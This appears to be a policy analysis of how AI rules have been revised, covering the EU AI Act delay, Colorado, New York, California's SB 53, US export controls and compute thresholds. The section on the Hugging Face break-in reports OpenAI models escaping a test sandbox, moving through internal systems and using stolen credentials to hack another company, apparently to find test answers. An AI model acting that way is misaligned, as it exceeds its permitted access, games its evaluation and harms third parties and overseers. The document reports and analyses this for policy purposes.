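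Their statistical model showed no detectable effect of opposition from organised groups on a challenger's chances. But groups have little reason to spend money fighting a proposal until it looks likely to pass, and this could hide a large effect. Suppose weak proposals attract no opponents and succeed 20% of the time, while strong ones would succeed 40% of the time if nobody opposed them. If lobbying cuts the strong proposals' chances to 20%, both kinds succeed equally often. Comparing them would then show no effect of opposition, even though it had stopped half of the strong proposals that would otherwise have passed.

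## How quickly have AI rules been revised so far?

Governments have changed most of the best-known AI rules within about two years of adopting them, usually before the main duties began. The EU postponed the most demanding part of its AI Act six days before that part was due to apply, and Colorado replaced its AI law without ever enforcing it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, but by early December no legislature was known to have amended an AI statute in response.

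### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in a lift. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties. The EU signed the act on 13 June 2024, according to its legal database, EUR-Lex, and it entered into force on 1 August. Its rules take effect in stages, with the bans applying from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from that August. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026.

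Companies were supposed to meet the high-risk duties by following technical standards. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these in 2023, but they missed an April 2025 deadline. Several governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amendments entered into force on 27 July.

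Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply with their duties under the EU AI Act, 16 months longer than before. Those built into products have until 2 August 2028, a year longer. The Commission wanted the duties to begin once it declared the standards ready, and by these dates at the latest, but legislators preferred fixed dates. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments did not delay the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models.

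The Commission proposed its GDPR amendments on the same day as its AI amendments, but the GDPR amendments were still stuck in Parliament in December 2026. The approaching start date of the high-risk AI duties probably explains much of the difference in speed. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), legislators gave the AI amendments the highest priority because those duties were due that August. The start date worked much like a sunset clause, pressing legislators to act because companies would otherwise have faced duties without the standards they needed to meet them.

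The legislators gave two main reasons for the changes. According to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), missing standards and authorities made compliance more expensive than expected. The Council also cited competitiveness, particularly the 2024 reports by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. Political pressure to lighten the rules came before any of the AI Act's duties applied. EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, three months after the Act entered into force.

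Late standards justify a delay, but they don't explain every change. Since February 2025, for example, companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which can determine whether a system counts as high-risk, and removed most machinery from the act's direct scope.

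Critics replied that the EU was weakening protection in the name of simplification. In November 2025 a coalition of 127 civil society groups and trade unions called the Commission's wider digital plans the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. The EU's data protection authorities accepted the aim of simplifying the rules, but in January 2026 they questioned the delay and asked legislators to keep the duties to train staff and to register systems that companies had judged exempt from the high-risk category. The Commission had wanted to remove both duties, but they survived in lighter forms.

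The 16-month delay will also permanently exempt some systems that the original date would have covered. High-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin generally don't have to comply unless their makers significantly change the design. The amending law confirms that this exemption covers later units of the same model. A company that sells its first unit in November 2027 can therefore keep selling an unchanged product without meeting the new requirements, apart from special rules for public authorities.

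### A new ban in the same law

The same amending law added a ban on AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and mainly targets "nudification" apps, which remove the clothes from people in photographs.

A developer breaks the ban by selling a system intended to make such images. It also breaks the ban if its system foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and it has not taken reasonable precautions. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make the images. The ban does not cover cartoons or images made with the person's explicit consent.

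Parliament and the Council added this ban to the Commission's proposal after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real women and of children around the start of 2026. Agence Europe links the ban to that scandal. The AI Act also requires the Commission to review the list of bans every year, but that review can't be the main cause, since the Commission had just proposed amendments without this ban.

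This is the clearest case so far of a scandal changing an AI statute. The change took about seven months. As with the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, legislators already had a bill before them, but this one was meant to relax the rules.

### Colorado's act that never applied

Colorado's AI Act of 17 May 2024 was the first broad AI law in an American state. It required companies to take care that AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, did not discriminate. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

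Colorado legislators tried and failed to amend the state's AI Act in the regular session of 2025. At a special session that August, they could not agree on how to divide responsibility between the companies that build AI systems and those that use them, so they only moved the start date to 30 June 2026. Businesses and the Trump administration pressed for further changes, and in December 2025 the administration issued an executive order against state AI laws.

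xAI sued in April 2026, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, 47 days before the original act was due to begin. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators along, but it did not start the revision. They had been trying to amend the act for two years and three sessions, according to Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

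The new act drops the duty to prevent discrimination and mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system has materially influenced an important decision about them. It is broader in one respect, because it ends the exemption for small businesses that use such systems, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, said of the first that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

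### New York and California

New York amended its law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, 98 days after the governor signed it. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governors of New York often sign a bill only after legislators promise to amend it at once (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after such a promise on 19 December 2025 and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

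Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing to replace nearly the whole text with California's frontier AI law, SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators accepted most of the Californian text but kept some stricter provisions, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. Hochul complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that technology companies had lobbied hard for a milder law.

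The New York amendment counts as a very fast revision, but the parties had agreed on it before the act existed, so it is closer to the last stage of drafting than to a response to experience. California's privacy act, which legislators corrected before it took effect, is a better example of a fast correction.

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report certain serious incidents to the state. It also tells a state department to recommend updates to definitions such as that of "frontier model", which is based partly on computing power, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The department can't change them itself. The law appears to have kept its original text through its first year, although OpenAI asked for amendments in August 2026.

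### Two American rules undone by a new president

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and gave federal agencies a long list of tasks. In September 2024 the commerce department proposed a regulation to make the reporting regular, but never finished it. Donald Trump, who had campaigned on repealing the order, revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. The AI order had lasted almost 15 months.

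The second rule lasted even less time. In its last week, the Biden administration limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, exempting about 18 close allies. Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips, objected strongly, as did several governments facing limits. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the commerce department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries.

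Neither change needed a vote in Congress. Industry pressure helps explain the decision on chips, but the change of president was probably necessary, since Nvidia had raised the same objections with the administration that wrote the rule. The department left older controls on sales to China in place.

### China's second layer

China revised its approach to AI-generated content within eight months by adding a second rule. On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, China's internet regulator and two ministries adopted rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images, voices and video. Providers had to check users' identities, label content that might mislead people, and require that anyone whose face or voice was edited be told and asked for consent.

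In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no chatbot provider could guarantee. After companies and academics commented, the final version of July 2023 required providers only to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems that companies don't offer to the public.

The 2023 measures are an example of layering, because they did not replace the 2022 rules and they refer providers back to those rules for labelling. No accident prompted the new measures, and the main reason for them was probably ChatGPT, which had made the technology far more widely used.

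### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for the answers to their test.

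Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own models as the source the following week. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion to California, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

State officials confirmed that the break-in fell below the reporting threshold. In July, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED he still thought the law was strong. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, by September he was saying that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

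On 21 August, ten days before the legislative session ended, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which the company had opposed, to models still in training or testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor such models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This would have covered the hack but little else.

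Newsom then signed many AI bills, including two that set up a state framework for independent AI audits (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). Legislators had introduced both audit bills in 2025, so the break-in can't have prompted them, though it may have won them votes. Neither dealt with the gap in SB 53. In November, Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, still listed serious-incident reporting among the things California needed to strengthen.

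### Bills, lawsuits and promises

Congress produced many bills after the break-in, but none had become law by 5 December. Within about a week, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, a Democratic congressman sought to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a pending bill on advanced AI (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 3 September, lawmakers from both parties unveiled a bill on the security of AI agents (Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

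Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate in September 2026, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). At a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI on 30 September, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause.

In December three serious bills on frontier AI were pending. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the commerce department with power to block dangerous models. The strictest would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising what the Trump administration already does. So federal practice may have changed more than the law has. Democrats take control of both chambers in January,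 but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear.

Legal action came faster than legislation. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, and a group of 15 states demanded an explanation. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that a non-profit sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's existing computer-access law. The non-profit asked the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other companies' systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit meritless. The state of California sued on 16 November, alleging that the company's safeguards were inadequate, according to the Los Angeles Times.

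These cases could still change the law without a new statute. A court could hold that an AI developer breaks a computer-access law when its agents hack somebody during a test. That would extend an old statute to a new technology, much as the EU's top court did when it applied the 1995 data protection directive to search engines. As of December, no court was known to have ruled on this.

The companies' own measures bind them much less, because a company can abandon such measures without anyone's permission. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and on 29 September leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump. The Future of Life Institute, which rates AI companies on safety, warned around the time of the break-in that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers.

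### Testing the accident hypothesis

Too little time has passed for the break-in to refute the idea that accidents cause revision. By 5 December it had been public for 142 days. Congress acted faster than that after the Firestone tyre failures and the news about thalidomide, but the 1938 drug act took eight months, and the midterm elections interrupted Congress's work in 2026. The break-in's effect is also hard to separate from other causes. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people familiar with a bipartisan Senate bill, its main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the dangers of AI.

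Two other scandals did lead to changes in 2026. One was the Grok scandal in Europe. The other began on 29 October, when the New York Times reported that American officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for a data centre company already accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. The commerce department issued an interim rule on advanced chips on 16 November, 18 days after the report.

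These cases differ in how easily someone could change the rule. The commerce department can revise export controls without a vote or prior public comment. European legislators were already negotiating an amending law when the Grok scandal broke. The break-in exposed a gap in a statute that California's legislature had almost no time left to close. A change in the industry's position helped pass the meat inspection law of 1906, but a similar change was not enough in California.

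The EU signed its amendments on 8 July, before the public knew of the break-in, but they entered into force 11 days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Counting them among the laws that followed the break-in could therefore be misleading.

### Are AI rules changing unusually fast?

Some of these changes came at a typical time. In the European study described earlier, laws were most likely to be amended for the first time in their first 20 to 30 months. The EU amended the AI Act after 25 months, and Colorado replaced its act after 24. But Colorado had already postponed its act after 15 months, and New York amended its law after three months.

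The same rough method gives a rate. Between adoption and either their first change or 5 December 2026, the four statutes from the EU, Colorado, New York and California were in existence unamended for about 58 months in total. Three of them changed:

3 / 58 ≈ 5.2% a month

This rate is about eight times the European study's figure of 0.65%. If New York's amendment counts as part of the original drafting, the rate drops to about 3.2%. Both estimates rest on very few changes. Three changes in 58 months are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 15%.

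The choice of laws is a bigger problem, because these four are famous partly for the fights over changing them. The many narrower AI laws that American states have passed have almost certainly been revised at a lower rate.

It is also unclear how much these changes show about how rules get revised in response to experience. Colorado's changes and the largest European one postponed or replaced duties that had not yet taken effect. The United States dropped its chip rule two days before companies had to comply with it, and New York's amended law won't apply until 2027. Legislators were mostly reacting to forecasts of what the rules would cost, often from the companies that would have to pay. Europe's easing of its staff training duty is an exception, because that duty had applied for more than a year.

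### When each rule first changed

The table lists three parts of the AI Act separately because the EU postponed one, tightened another and did not change the duties in the third.

| Rule | Adopted | First substantive amendment | Years between | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties in the AI Act (EU) | June 2024 | July 2026 (postponement) | 2.1 | Late standards and concern about competitiveness |
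| List of banned practices in the AI Act (EU) | June 2024 | July 2026 | 2.1 | Grok's sexualised images |
| General-purpose model duties in the AI Act (EU) | June 2024 | None known by December 2026 | More than 2.4 | |
| AI Act (Colorado) | May 2024 | August 2025 (postponement); replaced in May 2026 | 1.3; 2.0 to the replacement | Objections from businesses and the governor |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025 | March 2026 | 0.3 | Governor's condition for signing, after industry lobbying |
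| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | None known by December 2026 | More than 1.1 | OpenAI requested changes after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Executive order on AI (US) | October 2023 | January 2025 (revoked) | 1.2 | Change of president |
| Chip export rule (US) | January 2025 | May 2025 (withdrawal announced) | 0.3 | Change of president, and objections from Nvidia and foreign governments |
| Synthetic media rules (China) | November 2022 | None known; new measures added in July 2023 | 0.6 to the new measures | Release of ChatGPT |

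## What does the record imply for rules on frontier AI?

Judging by the older technologies, lawmakers will change the duties and dates in a frontier AI law within a few years, while its definitions and numbers may last for decades. The main frontier AI laws cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing, and that number is already going out of date.

### Rules that stick and rules that never arrive

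Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that early technology laws are "sticky". Companies reorganise around a new statute, the compliance work it creates gains defenders, and inertia keeps the statute in place even if it is poorly designed. One of their examples is a Californian flammability rule for furniture, which in effect became a national standard and spread flame retardants that may be toxic. They would have courts apply general liability principles, with narrow, temporary legislation only where those principles fall short.

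Their article gives examples of persistence but doesn't measure it. Freitas-Groff's study of close referendums does, and it found that most narrowly approved policies were still in force a century later. The study also supports the opposite worry, that a decision to wait can last a long time, because most narrowly rejected policies were still not in force after 100 years.

Scharre (2024) argues in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* that waiting for concrete harm before making rules will almost certainly mean acting too late. His reasons are that AI moves faster than policymaking, that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and that abilities spread quickly once one developer has them. If a developer has published a dangerous model for anyone to download, nobody can take it back.

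Passing a rule early also gives officials powers they can use later. The EU gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August 2026, days after the Hugging Face break-in became public, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Legislators had set that date two years before. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators that September, Europe had already put much of what he wanted into law, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*.

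In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that legislators don't have to choose between acting too early and waiting, because they can change a rule once they know more. They regard such changes as a normal part of regulating, but admit that rules usually persist because the agreement behind them was hard to reach.

The record of early amendment partly supports their optimism. European statutes were most likely to change in their first 20 to 30 months, and three of the four best-known AI statutes have already changed. Colorado replaced its act after two years, so inertia did not keep that one in place. But most of the changes to AI statutes delayed or reduced duties that had not yet taken effect, as people who fear weak rules would expect. The EU's ban on nudification apps is the main exception.

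In the older fields, the provisions that lasted were often definitions or figures, such as the required strength of a car seat, the 14-day limit on embryos, the 180-day rule for email and the plant-pest test for crops. Companies adapted to these or found technical ways around them. A compute threshold, which covers a model once its training passes a set number of calculations, is the same kind of provision.

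### How a compute threshold ages

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations used to train a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why regulators liked this measure. For several years, larger training runs were the main source of new abilities. They needed scarce chips and a great deal of energy, so governments could see which companies were scaling up and roughly predict how much more capable the next models would be.

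The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which gives its developer extra safety duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶, and so does California's SB 53. According to Scharre, the American threshold was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The administration chose it because it was higher than any publicly known model had reached, though nobody knew whether models of that size would be dangerous.

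A fixed figure covers different models as chips get cheaper. Scharre estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $155 million in 2024, and that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. The cost after *t* years is then

155 × 2^(−*t*/2.1) million dollars

which gives about $30 million in 2029. Training methods improve too. Scharre put the doubling time for their efficiency at 8.4 months, or 0.7 years, so the compute needed to match a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations falls to

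10²⁶ × 2^(−*t*/0.7)

The table applies both formulas. Its third column shows how much compute $100 million buys.

| Year | Cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Operations needed to match a 10²⁶ model of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $155 million | 0.6 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 2025 | $111 million | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2026 | $80 million | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
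| 2027 | $58 million | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 2028 | $41 million | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 2029 | $30 million | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁴ |

If the trends Scharre measured by early 2024 continue, a developer in 2028 could match a 2024 model trained at the American compute threshold for less than $1 million, using a fifth of the compute that triggers the EU's lower threshold. These projections could be quite wrong.

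The threshold catches more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10²⁶, it forecasts 45 to 148 models, with a median of 81. Based on the medians, raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would only about halve the number of models it covers. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan.

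A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models and still miss some capable ones. An EU official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said that many models had probably passed the EU's threshold, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that frontier abilities were possible with less compute.

Whether to raise or lower the compute threshold depends on its purpose. If the aim is to monitor the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as they grow. If models trained with 10²⁶ operations turn out to be dangerous, Scharre argues, the threshold may have to fall as training becomes more efficient. He also sees a case for leaving it unchanged, because it would still cover later models that match today's frontier forecasts with less compute. He expected frontier models to use 10²⁸ operations by the late 2020s, and developers to be able to match them with only 10²⁶ about five years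 later.

According to the same forecast, a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far, such as a tenth of it, would cover a steadier number of models. But it would stop covering a dangerous model once others had grown much larger.

### Adding a money test

SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and also cost more than $100 million to train. A 10²⁶ run initially cost close to $100 million, but on Scharre's figures the cost fell below that around the middle of 2025. From then on, only the cost condition would have mattered. The effective threshold would have been the compute that $100 million buys, which reaches 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations by 2029 in the table. If the bill had covered models that met either condition, the cost condition would have become redundant instead.

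As prices fall, a threshold set in dollars lets small companies use more compute without crossing it. But the compute it allows grows much more slowly than the compute used at the frontier. By Scharre's figures, $100 million buys about 39% more compute each year, while the compute used in the largest training runs was more than tripling each year.

Cost is also hard to define. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) reports that there is no standard method for deciding which activities to count. Scharre cites an estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $50 million, and a statement by OpenAI's chief executive that the company spent $100 million, a figure that may include earlier experiments. Depending on the figure used, the same model could fall well below a $100 million threshold or right at it. SB 53 avoids this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for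 frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Accountants already measure revenue, but a small company with a dangerous model would escape those duties.

### Thresholds that officials can change

The AI Act requires the Commission to update the Act's threshold by delegated act as technology changes, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The best precedent for this design is the NIH's guidelines on gene splicing. Once the agency had a procedure for changing them, it published 13 rounds of changes in under four years.

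The Commission has been slower. In July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold for "systemic" AI models to ease the burden on their companies, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April 2026 it still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). It is not known to have changed the figure by early December.

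Two other provisions make the delay less serious. A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on its capabilities.

Guidance can change faster still. The Commission's 2025 consultation paper suggested a separate threshold of 10²² operations for what counts as a general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final guidelines that July raised it to 10²³.

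*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) examines how eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 can be revised. Six allow any part to change, but only through the full legislative procedure. The AI Act gives the Commission more power to make changes, but only legislators can alter its definition of an AI system. Under all eight laws, only the Commission can start a revision, so a problem that a national regulator notices can lead to one only if the Commission takes it up.

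The Commission can remove a use from the act's high-risk list if the use no longer poses a significant risk and overall protection does not fall. Schrepel also writes, incorrectly, that the Commission can only add uses.

Delegated acts can update numbers in a law but cannot change its basic structure. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk, and Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. They could do this because ChatGPT appeared before the act was final. If the EU had finished the act a year earlier, it could not have added that chapter through a delegated act.

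### Reviews, expiry dates and delayed starts

SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Japan's privacy law is the best precedent, because the regulator's first review led to a substantial amendment. The Californian department can only recommend changes, though. The Commission's reviews of the GDPR were just as regular, and the first two led to no changes.

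American agencies' reviews of their own rules have had uneven results. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* reports that nine agencies examined more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that they had revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time. Frazier takes this as a sign that legislators may well get statutes wrong too, but the 90% figure is weak evidence because agencies may have mostly chosen to review rules they already wanted to change.

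Dickinson and Frazier prefer sunset clauses because a law's supporters must then use evidence to justify renewing it. The best precedent is the law on drug review fees, but its sunset clause worked because drug companies would suffer if the law lapsed. AI developers, by contrast, would be free of a safety duty when it expired, so its supporters would need a new majority to renew it, while opponents could wait. A sunset clause would put more pressure on developers if it ended something they wanted, such as protection from stricter state laws.

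The same paper also suggests sunrise clauses, which delay a law until regulators have the staff or tests to enforce it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed one that would have made high-risk duties wait for the technical standards, but legislators chose fixed dates. The Commission's proposal did include a final date. Without one, anyone who can slow the preparations could postpone the law.

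### Incident duties and broad wording

Some duties can begin when something goes wrong, such as a duty to report the event or to stop using the system. The closest precedent is NHTSA's 2021 order on crashes involving automated vehicles, which the agency amended three times in about four years. Such reports also supply evidence for the next revision.

Incident-reporting rules have to define in advance what counts as an incident. SB 53 covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and the break-in at Hugging Face caused none of these. A wider definition could include near misses, such as a model escaping its test environment. It would also produce many trivial reports, and NHTSA later cut the reporting of minor crashes for this reason.

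Legislators can also write rules that describe the result they want instead of the technology. The EU's 1995 data protection directive worked this way, and its broad definition of personal data let judges apply it to search engines. Liability law is broader still. Dickinson and Frazier point out that defamation has never depended on whether a human wrote the words, so courts can extend it to a chatbot's output.

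The American steamboat act of 1838 shows the risk of broad wording. It required "suitable" lifeboats, and inspectors disagreed about what that meant. Technology-neutral wording can go out of date too. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", and Dickinson and Frazier note that courts have still struggled to apply it to AI. Regulators also cannot tell from general wording which training runs to watch. Scharre defends compute thresholds for this reason. A developer knows the size of a run before it starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

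Cases since *Loper Bright* suggest that broad statutory wording also helps US agencies in court. Congress could therefore leave more room for later updates by telling an agency to set an "appropriate" threshold than by fixing it at 10²⁶ in the statute.

### Drafts written before an accident

In the accidents and scandals covered earlier, the best-supported factor in rule revision was having a draft ready. Keeping a draft is also cheap. An agency could keep a draft amendment for each kind of failure it thinks likely and update it as models change.

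California had no such draft for the gap the break-in exposed, and OpenAI's request to extend SB 53 came near the end of the session. The yearly review could produce such drafts if the technology department wrote proposed amendments along with its recommendations.

A draft prepared before an accident is based on an imagined one, so it may not suit the accident that happens. Whoever keeps such drafts also gains influence when legislators are in a hurry. The drug act of 1938 benefited from the years officials had spent documenting gaps in the old law. A company could prepare just as carefully and offer a narrow amendment that covers little beyond the last incident.

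### The case against easy revision

A procedure that makes a rule easy to strengthen usually also makes it easy to weaken. The FCC could adopt, repeal and restore net neutrality rules because three votes were enough each time. In Europe, the delegated act that could lower the compute threshold could also raise it, as France and Germany wanted. Britain's own regulator considers the country's 14-day limit on embryo research out of date, but the limit has been protected from short-lived majorities for 36 years.

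Legislators could let officials tighten a rule on their own but require a vote to loosen it. The AI Act partly does this by setting a condition on removing uses from its high-risk list. But a rule that began too strict would stay strict, which is the outcome Dickinson and Frazier fear most.

Companies also need to know in advance which duties will apply, because a developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model before releasing it. Frazier warns that a vague sunset clause leaves companies unsure whether a law will survive, and Bertuzzi called the EU's threshold an early test of whether rules can be adaptable and still legally predictable.

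One partial solution is to set the method of revision in advance. A threshold tied to a published formula would change without a vote, as some minimum wages do with inflation, and companies could estimate next year's figure. Regulators would still have to verify how much compute the largest training runs used, which developers may want to keep secret.

Companies also tend to value stable rules most when they find the rules acceptable. Nvidia pressed for the withdrawal of the chip export rule before companies had to comply with it, and European businesses welcomed a delay to duties they had been preparing for.

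### Where the comparison with older technologies fails

Frontier AI has changed much faster than cars or telephones did. Scharre found that the compute in the largest training runs was doubling every seven months. The EU first amended the AI Act 25 months after adopting it, which was quick by the standards of the older fields. At that rate the largest run would have grown by a factor of

2^(25/7) ≈ 12

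in the meantime. NHTSA's seat standard is 59 years old, but it still describes something recognisable as a car seat. A rule about AI models can lose its subject much sooner, so the old intervals between revisions are probably too long to be safe for AI.

Few companies build frontier models, because development costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. Officials can therefore deal with each company directly, and a company can change its own practice within days, as OpenAI did when it paused training. Among the older fields, the closest match is American telephone service under AT&T. Its largest changes came from a lawsuit and a judge's supervision, while Congress left the core of the statute alone for 62 years. The number of companies may grow if the cost of matching an older frontier model keeps falling, as Scharre projected.

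The remedies also differ. A carmaker can recall a faulty car, and in 1937 inspectors could seize the remaining bottles of poisoned medicine, but no one can recall or seize a model that thousands of people have already copied.

Many older rules improved after small or repeated harms. Airbags killed children one or two at a time, and steamboat boilers exploded for decades before Congress wrote an effective law. If AI's first serious harm were very large, such as a biological attack that a model helped to plan, lawmakers would not have had a series of smaller accidents to learn from. No first harm in the histories of cars, telephones, biotechnology or data protection was that large.

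The break-in at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, shows that AI failures can also start small and serve as a warning. One case is not enough to show that the next failure will be as mild.
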